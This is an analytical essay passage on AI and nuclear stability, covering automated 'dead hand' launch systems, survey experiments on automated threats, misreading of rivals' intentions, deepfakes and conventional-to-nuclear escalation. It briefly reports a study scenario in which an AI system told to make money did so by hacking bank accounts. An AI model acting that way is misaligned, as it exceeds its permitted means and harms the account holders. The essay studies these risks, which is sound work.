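Witnesses disagree about how much of this needed a human decision. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. The missile engineer Viktor Surikov, interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, said he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger. He said defence industry leaders approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on General Korobushin's advice. Yet Korobushin had told Hines and colleagues nine months earlier that such a system was in place and that nobody would need to push a button. Asked whether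 an earthquake could set it off, he replied that it was switched off except in a crisis. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), General Danilevich said the Soviet Union had judged automatic systems too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them.

Soviet papers from the 1980s, cited in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), support Surikov and Danilevich. They describe a plan to switch the system to automatic in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary. The plan did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

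People therefore probably remained in control at two points. First, the forces physically could not launch until the leadership issued a preliminary command. Second, if contact with the leadership was later lost and sensors confirmed nuclear explosions, someone at a reserve command post would assess the situation and decide whether to launch. Podvig says we don't know how much freedom that person would have had. The United States had a similar arrangement that relied less on machinery. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, its commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

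Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders more patient. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who both knew the system, said it was meant to stop leaders from launching too early in a crisis, according to a magazine passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. In the launch-on-warning threshold, C/(B + C), B is the value of launching early and C is the harm of a mistaken war. Guaranteed retaliation reduces B. If C is 100 and B falls from 100 to 10, a leader should be 91 per cent sure before launching, instead of 50 per cent. However, RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

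### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an AI system of this kind because of "attack-time compression". A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, a fifth of the time a land-based missile takes. If an enemy believed it could kill the president or cut communications before any order went out, deterrence would fail.

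They considered three other remedies: forces that could better survive an attack, a policy of pre-emption, and weapons near the enemy's borders that would put it under the same time pressure. Their AI system would go further than Perimeter by choosing a response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, give the president a larger role. Soon after the election, the president would go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the chosen response that best fit the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary, the plan Soviet leaders had declined to adopt.

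Advance planning helps because presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to decide. Manual mode already provides this benefit, so automatic mode adds only the guarantee that retaliation will happen without the president.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the threat was not new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon underwater drone could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in landlocked Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could hit Washington, but that has been true for decades, and American missile submarines would still be at sea after such a strike.

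O'Brien also doubted that a program could handle the evidence. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned software that plays the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a war, the enemy would feed false data to some sensors and destroy others. A program that ignored the resulting gaps in its data might fail to retaliate, and one that treated them as signs of attack might start a war.

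Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design addresses the second danger by having several different algorithms assess the same data and requiring a human to step in if they disagree. This reduces false alarms, but it also weakens the guarantee of retaliation, because the system is supposed to work when the humans in charge are dead. If three algorithms each recognised 90 per cent of attacks and erred independently, all three would recognise only 73 per cent, and the other 27 per cent would go to a human.

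Rivals already have good reason to believe that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its homeland, since its submarines would survive. O'Brien's cheaper alternatives to automation address the remaining doubt. They include mobile command posts, a president's aircraft that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort like those on British submarines. Automation can add more credibility to a threat that a rival would otherwise dismiss, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest.

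### The Estonia experiments

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a threat of that kind. They asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has a treaty commitment to help defend it. In this scenario, Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

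In one version of the scenario, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version that the system is on.

Participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said how much they would support British participation in such strikes, which measured the threat's effectiveness. Other questions covered the risk of an accidental launch, the threat from Russia, military spending and nuclear disarmament.

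Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, they split 800 citizens between the two versions. In February 2024, they repeated it with about 1,060 citizens and milder wording that no longer said a computer "rather than Putin" would have the final say. In October 2024, they gave the milder wording to 117 MPs. Because this sample was small, each MP read both versions in random order.

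| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

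In a later summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that the public's expectation of a launch rose by over 13 points. They describe a sample of over 1,000 citizens, so the figure probably comes from the second survey.

In the first survey, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly change how threatening participants found Russia or their views on military spending and disarmament, perhaps because a nuclear threat of either kind pushed those answers close to their limits.

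The public's fear of accidents complicates the result. Automation raised the chance of a launch that people expected by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it stayed behind the line, so they could expect no more protection from backing down than before. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make a target back down. That would make sense if backing down ended the crisis and led Putin to switch the machine off, but not if he left it running to guard what he had taken.

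The MPs were less willing to risk an automated launch than one ordered by a human, even though they did not think it was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

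The first explanation works only if MPs dislike unclear odds for their own sake, because someone who simply weighs up expected losses would find a 39 per cent chance equally bad whether the estimate is firm or shaky. Many people do dislike unclear odds, as Ellsberg argued in 1961, so MPs may too. Schwartz and Horowitz also draw a comparison with Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite loss outweighs a finite cost. This is less helpful, because backing down would not reduce the chance of nuclear war to zero either. The second explanation fits politicians well. An experiment could test it by telling some MPs that their answers would determine a decision that voters would never learn of.

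A third possibility is that the MPs' result arose by chance. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With three outcomes, the probability that at least one would look that strong by chance is closer to 6 per cent. The first public survey found a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the second did not clearly confirm it.

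The 39 per cent estimate may be the most informative result. MPs read that the response was completely automated and that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. If they had accepted that a machine would launch regardless of what Putin wanted, their estimate should have risen towards 100 per cent. Apparently they assumed that the system might fail, or that Putin could still stop it.

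### Whether a leader could tie his hands this way

Participants in the experiments were told that the machine existed. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, which Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge would be extremely hard. No state would share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A test could show that the rockets and radio links worked, but not that no human was involved in the decision. Lowther and McGiffin's design has a switch between manual and automatic, and an outsider could not see its position. A rival would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and what the other state's leader said in public.

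A rival may not need to be certain that the announcement is true, however. Suppose it thinks, like the MPs, that a human-controlled threat has a 39 per cent chance of ending in a launch, and that a working machine would be sure to fire. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the announcement is true, its estimate of the chance of a launch rises to 51 per cent. If the stakes are modest, that increase could be enough to change its decision.

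The announcement also has to describe a machine that cannot be switched off. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film Dr. Strangelove, the title character insists that a doomsday machine must be impossible to untrigger. But a leader making threats over Estonia would want an off switch, to correct a false alarm and to end the danger once NATO had given way. If he keeps the switch, NATO can gamble that he will use it. The machine then commits him only in the minutes between detection and launch, when he may not have time to switch it off.

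An adversary can also work around a fixed trigger. The Estonia threat covers only missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could send infantry and artillery instead. A human leader could treat that as a violation, but a program would do nothing unless its designers had foreseen the move. Broadening the trigger to cover every kind of intervention would close the gap but produce more false alarms.

Whether a leader would hand the decision to a machine depends on incentives. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 20 and war meant a loss of 100. If there is a one in five chance that the target will defy an automated threat, the expected loss from war is 20, as much as the prize is worth. A leader who keeps control can still back down if the target defies the threat. False alarms add to the risk, since a machine that raised one on 0.1 per cent of days would have about a 3 per cent chance of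 starting a war by mistake during a 30-day crisis. Soviet leaders greatly feared an American first strike but still refused full automation, which is consistent with this reasoning.

Schwartz and Horowitz also expect most leaders to refuse to automate nuclear launch. They think exceptions are most plausible when a leader is losing on the battlefield and needs a gamble to survive, or does not trust his own officers. Such a leader may already stand to lose a great deal from peace, which makes the risk easier to accept. A country that fears losing its leadership might also automate for defensive reasons and later find that it could use the system for coercion. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a treaty against automated launch, but concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

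If real automation has such serious drawbacks and claims of it are so hard to check, lying about it is tempting. Suppose that of every 100 leaders who might make such a threat, five would automate and announce it. If 19 of the other 95 bluffed, about one announcement in five would be true. If all 95 bluffed, only one in 20 would be true, and an announcement would not change a rival's estimate of whether the leader had automated. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders caught lying would also have more trouble getting rivals to believe their later claims.

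In the extract from Isegoria, Schelling distinguishes between nations that bluff and nations that threaten sincerely but later change their minds. Automation deals with changes of mind but not with bluffing, because a leader can still lie about having switched on the machine. Rivals then have to judge whether he has switched it on, rather than whether he would give the order.

### The secret doomsday machine

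In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without authority. While trying to recall them, the president learns that the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth's surface if a bomb falls on Soviet territory. The machine works and nobody can switch it off, but it has deterred no one because the Soviet Union has not yet announced it.

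In *Dr. Strangelove*, announcing the doomsday machine might not have prevented the catastrophe. The president already wanted to avoid war, the general who ordered the attack had acted alone, and the last bomber could not be recalled because its radio was broken. A threat can influence only people who know about it and can still change course, and an automatic response goes ahead even if the other government is trying to stop the attack.

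The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too. Soviet officials feared that the United States would otherwise find a way to disable the system, according to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, excerpted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). He adds that they also built it to deter themselves. Secrecy did not undermine that purpose, because only Soviet leaders had to know that retaliation was assured.

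Perimeter was of little use as a threat to the United States while it was secret. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test, but it looked unremarkable. When Blair published his account nine years later, other specialists thought it unlikely but not impossible, according to The Independent. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Thompson, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Lowther and McGiffin say that Washington, after learning of Perimeter, signalled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If they are right, the system did influence American policy, but only after the United States knew about it.

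A government with an AI version would face the same choice between secrecy and proof. To convince a rival, it would have to reveal something about the system's sensors and communication links, which the rival could use to attack or deceive them. A letter of last resort involves less of a trade-off, because a rival can know that the letter exists and that the submarine is at sea without learning anything that would help it prevent the launch.

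## How AI weapons change the reading of an adversary's intentions

A government that spots a rival's drone near its missile bases has to judge what the rival intends. Such judgements determine p, the probability of attack, in the first-strike calculation. They are often wrong, and AI could make them worse by making it harder to tell what a rival can do and by acting in ways that nobody ordered. It might also help analysts notice their own mistakes.

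### How governments infer intentions

Much of the theory on reading intentions comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he describes a state's intentions as how it thinks it would act in a wide range of future situations (Jervis, 1968). Its leaders may not know how they would act, so even a spy in the cabinet room could not always find out.

Jervis's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* divides evidence about intentions into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a promise not to invade an island. Honest and dishonest governments can send the same signal, so it proves little by itself. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to what a state can or will do, such as the absence of landing craft within a thousand miles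 of that island. This tie makes an index harder to fake.

Indices can mislead too, because many military preparations serve both attack and defence. This creates the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another. The United States may want Golden Dome only to protect its cities, but Chinese planners could see it as a way to stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

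Jervis contrasted two models of how such rivalries work. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds by taking more precautions itself. Threats make this worse, and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive and sees concessions as a sign of weakness, so firmness helps. A rival's new missiles fit either model. Jervis thought that people who disagreed about which model applied to the Cold War differed mainly over what the Soviet Union wanted rather than how international politics works in general.

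A government that picks the wrong model will choose the wrong policy, and several common errors make picking the wrong model more likely. Leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Jervis cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suit colours reversed, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. He doesn't consider this habit irrational in itself, because nobody could think clearly if they revised every theory whenever they met an odd fact. Leaders also see a rival as more centralised and disciplined than it is. Leaders who have peaceful aims and aren't hiding them assume the rival can see those aims.

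### Software that nobody can count

During the Cold War, American and Soviet analysts counted missile silos in satellite photographs. Later treaties let inspectors visit the bases. The counts limited what each side could plausibly fear, though they did not reveal intentions.

A photograph of a drone does not show what its software can do. Two drones that look identical may run different models, and an update can change both overnight. Letting a rival inspect the code would help the rival defeat the system, an obstacle Schwartz and Horowitz also found for automated launch systems. Even a government willing to accept that risk could show only the current version, which it could later replace.

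According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, radioactive debris revealed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but no such physical evidence will show when a rival's AI becomes much more capable. American and British weather aircraft collected the debris on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result until they saw more intelligence. The success of DeepSeek surprised many Americans even though the Chinese company worked largely in the open.

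Jervis argued that the more ambiguous the evidence is, the more people's beliefs shape how they interpret it. Officials can therefore assume the worst about China's software if they think China is aggressive, or the best if they think it is frightened, with little evidence to correct them.

Opinion polling suggests how beliefs about a rival could feed an arms race. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, of whom 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them. If people in the other country felt the same way, both publics could come to support weapons that neither had wanted, and a false belief that the rival was building them would be enough to start this process. However, the survey did not ask what people thought the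 other country intended to do with its weapons.

Surveillance built for conventional war can also find nuclear weapons. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to find the Chinese mobile missiles that threaten its ships and bases. One of these, the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Software that finds DF-26 launchers will find them whichever warhead they carry, and might find other nuclear launchers too. The United States could promise to use the software only against conventional forces, but China would have no way to check.

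American planners could also find it hard to judge China's intentions. According to the Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have discussed using large numbers of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow straits. American attack submarines use some of the same waters, so Beijing could say that the drones were there to protect its surface fleet from them. That might be true, but American planners would still have to consider what the drones could do to their second-strike capability.

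### An order or a malfunction

An autonomous weapon, like a human agent, may act in ways its government does not want, and the government may be unable to explain why. In the late 1880s, for example, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Jervis writes that each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy. Both therefore saw hostility in a rival that was trying to make peace.

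Misreading an accident can also kill people quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people on board. That month, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts that the Soviet side would not have fired at a passenger plane, but "everything pointed in the other direction" (Miles, 2020, *The War Scare That Wasn't*). Ten years later, the International Civil Aviation Organization concluded that the crew had failed to notice that the autopilot was not following the planned route.

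Suppose India and Pakistan are in a crisis, and an autonomous Indian surveillance drone crosses the border. It circles for 20 minutes near a Pakistani garrison that houses mobile nuclear missiles, then flies home.

Officials in Delhi know that nobody ordered this. Jamming had cut off the drone's satellite navigation, and its software mistook one river valley for another. Because the drone was alone and unarmed, they assume Pakistan will see that it was an accident. When Pakistan moves its launchers out of the garrison, they do not connect the move with the drone, and they wonder whether Pakistan is preparing to attack. Jervis describes this error too. People tend to explain a rival's unwelcome behaviour by the rival's motives and overlook their own part in causing it.

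Officials in Islamabad see that India has just photographed the missiles they would need for retaliation, just when India would most want the pictures. Suppose they had put the chance that India was preparing a strike at 10 per cent. They think there is a 30 per cent chance that India would order such a drone flight if it were preparing a strike, and a 2 per cent chance if it were not. In either case, they allow a 1 per cent chance that a malfunction would cause one. By Bayes' rule, the flight raises their estimate from 10 to 53 per cent. If they knew that jamming often sent these drones astray, and put the chance of a malfunction at 20 per cent, their estimate would rise only to 18 per cent.

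If an Indian drone strayed into Pakistan by accident, India could calm Pakistan by admitting that its drones are unreliable. But Pakistan would learn how to defeat them, and India could use the same excuse after sending one on purpose. A phone call to explain the accident is a signal, which India would also send if it were planning a surprise attack. Grounding every drone of that type would be closer to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake, because India would lose pictures it needed for a strike. But India would also lose its view of Pakistan's forces in the middle of a crisis.

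*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that governed dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. The new agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. If India had explained before a crisis what its drones do when they lose navigation, Pakistan could compare a drone's path with that description. The comparison would help only if India had described the drones honestly and understood them well enough to describe them accurately.

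If Pakistan shot the drone down instead, the crisis might still be containable. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of American planners and told them that a fictional country had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. The four teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force, and none recommended military strikes. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft, and were told four people had died, recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost a crewed aircraft.

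Events in 2015 followed the same pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones that October, but after Turkey downed a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Drones may still cause more incidents. In a later talk reported in *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, Lin-Greenberg said leaders may start confrontations more readily when they are not risking a crew.

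His wargames used remotely piloted aircraft and tested how people respond to a loss, not what they think a rival's machine was sent to do. There are very few experiments on how people assign intent to autonomous weapons, and none seems to have asked people to interpret a rival's stray machine. The closest military example is the wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which had 214 participants in 48 teams. They played American officials after an AI-enabled weapon on their own side misfired and caused casualties in China's maritime militia. The players knew it was an accident, and none had to interpret it as Chinese officials would. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied whom the American public blames when a drone strike kills civilians by mistake, but those participants were also judging their own side.

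*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested how people assign blame in a non-military case. Participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user and thought it had done more to cause the outcome. If officials judged a border crossing by a rival's AI-controlled drone in the same way, they might readily accept that the rival's government had not ordered it. But the user in the story was an ordinary person with an innocent request. Officials who already distrust a rival and see it as tightly controlled might well conclude that its government had ordered the crossing. A direct test would describe the same crossing to all participants, vary whether a crew, a remote pilot or software was flying the aircraft, and ask how likely it was that the rival's leaders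 had ordered it.

Software advising those officials might not correct them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that language models in simulated crises also mistook accidents for deliberate escalation.

### Fabricated words and pictures

Governments have always been able to send false signals, but their audience could usually be fairly sure who had sent them. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images, make the source less certain. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023, another fake led people to believe that President Putin had announced a full mobilisation on state television. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article, warns that a deepfake could convince a leader that a nuclear first strike was under way.

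A fake video of a missile attack is less likely to mislead a government than a fake recording of a rival leader's private conversation. The government could check its satellites and radars for signs of an attack, but it has few ways to check what a leader said in private. Secretly recorded conversations are persuasive because the speakers do not seem to know that outsiders are listening, so governments tend to treat them as reliable evidence of intentions. A fake recording of Putin telling his generals to prepare a strike would exploit that trust, especially if it confirmed what Western officials already believed.

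Deepfakes could also make genuine reassurances harder to trust. On 28 October 1962, to save time, the Soviet Union used Radio Moscow to broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. A president who heard a similar broadcast today might first want proof that it was real. A secure hotline can provide that proof between governments, but it would not calm a public that had seen a frightening fake. If the fake was a supposedly secret recording, the other government could use the hotline to deny it but not to prove it was fake.

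The Modern War Institute article adds that advanced AI could insert false images into a satellite feed or imitate people in a country's nuclear chain of command. False satellite images would be worse than false speeches in one respect, because they would corrupt the physical evidence analysts use to check what leaders say.

### The KGB's search for signs of attack

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to use computers to work out whether the United States was about to attack. The KGB called the project RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, and the new American missiles due in Europe in late 1983 made them more afraid of another surprise attack.

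In May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact intelligence agencies agreed to cooperate on early warning, and in February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a preliminary list of signs to watch for. According to Miles, the evidence that interested them included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums moving their exhibits to safety.

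RYAN was meant to rely on indices instead of what American leaders said. Most of these signs had innocent explanations, and their absence was not very reassuring. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records a KGB general, Shapkin, explaining that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might produce only some of the expected signs. Shapkin also worried that a large number of signs could mislead the analysts.

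The computer's part in this is disputed. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the report after a 12-year effort to have it declassified. According to the board, the model calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power by 1984. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's view that the Soviet side was "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare.

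If the model worked as described, it was easy to read too much into its output. The figure of 45 per cent depended on weights that Soviet specialists had chosen, so it could make their own assumptions look like precise findings. It also measured strength, not intentions. Anyone who inferred from American superiority that an attack was coming had to assume that the United States would strike once it was strong enough.

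Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The intelligence services were arguing over which signs to include and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. East German officials doubted that the computers would work. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Soviet party official, pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for missile attacks, and thought Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own. Wolf's note supports Miles, showing that the KGB set up a special RYAN division only in July 1984 and that the names of its sections were still provisional that August.

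The two accounts may partly describe different things, since a model that compared Soviet and American power could have been running while the KGB was still designing a system to warn of an attack. But Jones and colleagues think the board's new details about RYAN probably came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, and the Warsaw Pact documents Miles uses do not show leaders relying on a computer.

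### How close Able Archer came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised going to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some details were unusually realistic. According to Jones and colleagues, aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads, and participants sometimes referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". In the wider series of exercises that autumn, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

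The Soviet response was unusual too. The 1990 report describes more than 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and a halt to nearly all other military flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence at the US Air Force's European headquarters, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in return. The board praised the decision but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

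The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. It blamed American analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders must know Washington was not going to start a war. Miles reports that American planners kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal, but this could reassure only observers who noticed who was missing and understood why.

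Miles thinks war was never close. Able Archer took place every year, and Warsaw Pact intelligence officers had recognised the 1980 exercise as a simulation of nuclear war. The claim that disaster was near comes mainly from Gordievsky. Senior Soviet officials did not mention the exercise in otherwise candid memoirs, and several described the destruction of the Korean airliner as the more dangerous episode. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader the following year, privately told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

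Andropov sounded less calm in a secret speech he gave while still head of the KGB, in which he warned of a real risk of war. The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech with other documents that, in its view, confirm that Soviet officials feared "to varying degrees" that the West would launch a first strike under cover of the 1983 exercises. That phrase could cover anyone from a general who wanted his aircraft ready to a leader considering a strike of his own.

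There is much better evidence that Soviet commanders feared an attack than that the leadership did. The Soviet alert suggests that some commanders took the danger seriously enough to prepare for it. No available document shows the leadership considering a pre-emptive attack, but many Soviet archives remain closed, so it may have done so. The alert was dangerous in either case. If Perroots had recommended a matching American alert, Soviet officers would have seen American forces preparing for war during an exercise they already suspected. RYAN probably contributed little to the danger, because it was barely working.

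### Whether AI could correct worst-case thinking

Jervis thought leaders more often overestimate a rival's hostility than underestimate it. An AI system that compared each new event with a long record of similar ones might reduce this error. In 1983, for example, it could have shown Soviet analysts which features of Able Archer had appeared in earlier exercises and which were new. It would have flagged the dummy warheads, but also shown that a rehearsal of nuclear war was normal for November.

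Software could also search for evidence that distinguishes one explanation from another. In April 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway but expected them to break out into the Atlantic. The early part of the route fitted a breakout and an invasion equally well. A program that listed both explanations could have shown officers that the ships' course so far was no reason to prefer either, and where the two routes would separate.

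Better information can prevent aggression as well as false alarms. Lin-Greenberg describes an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim for "deterrence by detection", in which drones expose a rival's preparations early enough for others to respond. A state that expects to be caught has less reason to try a surprise attack. AI could help by sorting the drones' images and by checking a possibly forged recording against other evidence, such as where the speaker was that day. These checks would be most useful if they drew on sources the forger had no access to.

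But a program designed to make analysts less suspicious would sometimes be wrong. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain. Both fitted each event to what they already believed, and Churchill's belief happened to be right. Until Germany seized Czech lands in March 1939, its demands were consistent with a wish to unite all Germans, so a program that gave fair weight to every explanation might have treated Chamberlain's as plausible for longer. Jervis adds that suspicion can be a reasonable policy even when it is usually mistaken, if trusting an aggressor would do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

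Mistaking a hostile nuclear rival for a harmless one, or the reverse, could be catastrophic, so the best use of an AI program that assesses a rival's intentions may depend on the decision it informs. Suspicion is a good reason to hide missiles or send another submarine to sea, because those steps protect a state even if the rival turns out to be harmless, but it is a poor reason to launch. A program that showed a leader which innocent explanations were still possible would be most valuable when he was considering a launch, provided that he had time to read its output.

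## Speed and unintended escalation

A war between nuclear-armed states would probably begin with conventional weapons, and AI is making conventional war faster. Software already helps armies pick out targets, and it may soon coordinate the defences of whole fleets. If the fighting moves too fast for leaders to keep up, they may come close to using nuclear weapons before deciding whether the dispute is worth the risk.

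### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

SIPRI (2025) classifies escalation by what the state intended. In deliberate escalation, a state means to raise the level of conflict. In inadvertent escalation, a state chooses an act without foreseeing that its rival will escalate in response. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorized act.

Suppose a navy sinks a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. If the admiral wanted to weaken the enemy's arsenal, the escalation is deliberate. If he wanted to protect a convoy and didn't realise how the enemy would interpret the loss, it is inadvertent. If a torpedo's software misidentified the submarine as another vessel, it is accidental. In all three cases, the enemy has to guess why the submarine was sunk.

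In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn, formerly of RAND, described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) explains that the ladder starts with a non-violent cold war, reaches limited nuclear use at about rung 15 and ends with a "spasm" in which states fire without any plan. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, doubts that leaders can see which rung they are on and stop there, as the ladder suggests. She expects AI and other new technologies to cause "wormhole escalation", in which a conflict jumps unpredictably between distant rungs, for instance because someone feeds false data to a system that assesses threats.

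### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Forces, sensors and command systems often serve both conventional and nuclear purposes, which analysts call entanglement. SIPRI's examples include American early-warning satellites that watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear weapons but also have a conventional role against ships, and Russia's Iskander system, which launches short-range missiles with either kind of warhead.

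In a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, American software might identify a radar that guides Chinese air defences, and a commander might approve a strike on it so that his aircraft could get through. If the radar also watched for nuclear missiles, China would lose part of its warning network. Chinese officers could not tell whether the Americans were clearing a path for aircraft or hiding a nuclear attack, and they might assume the worst, as NORAD was once prepared to do when it lost a sensor.

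AI could make such incidents more frequent by increasing the number of strikes. If one target in 200 has a nuclear role that planners have missed, an army that strikes 50 targets a day will hit one every four days, while an army that strikes 1,000 a day will hit five every day, leaving diplomats little time to explain each one. Software could reduce the problem by checking every proposed target against a list of nuclear sites, but it would miss any site that intelligence agencies had not identified.

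Automated planning could also cut the time an enemy has to interpret an attack. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating the example of a conventionally armed American long-range missile that fails on launch. A battle-management program might reassign the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That would be efficient, but China might then have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

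Cyber intrusions are ambiguous because spying on a network and preparing to disable it both begin with breaking in. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) describes talks in which Chinese and American experts identified several such dangers, including espionage against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), attacks on shared systems by people who did not intend to affect nuclear operations, and attacks by third parties hoping to provoke a war. A government that found foreign code in its satellite network during a crisis could not easily tell which of these it faced.

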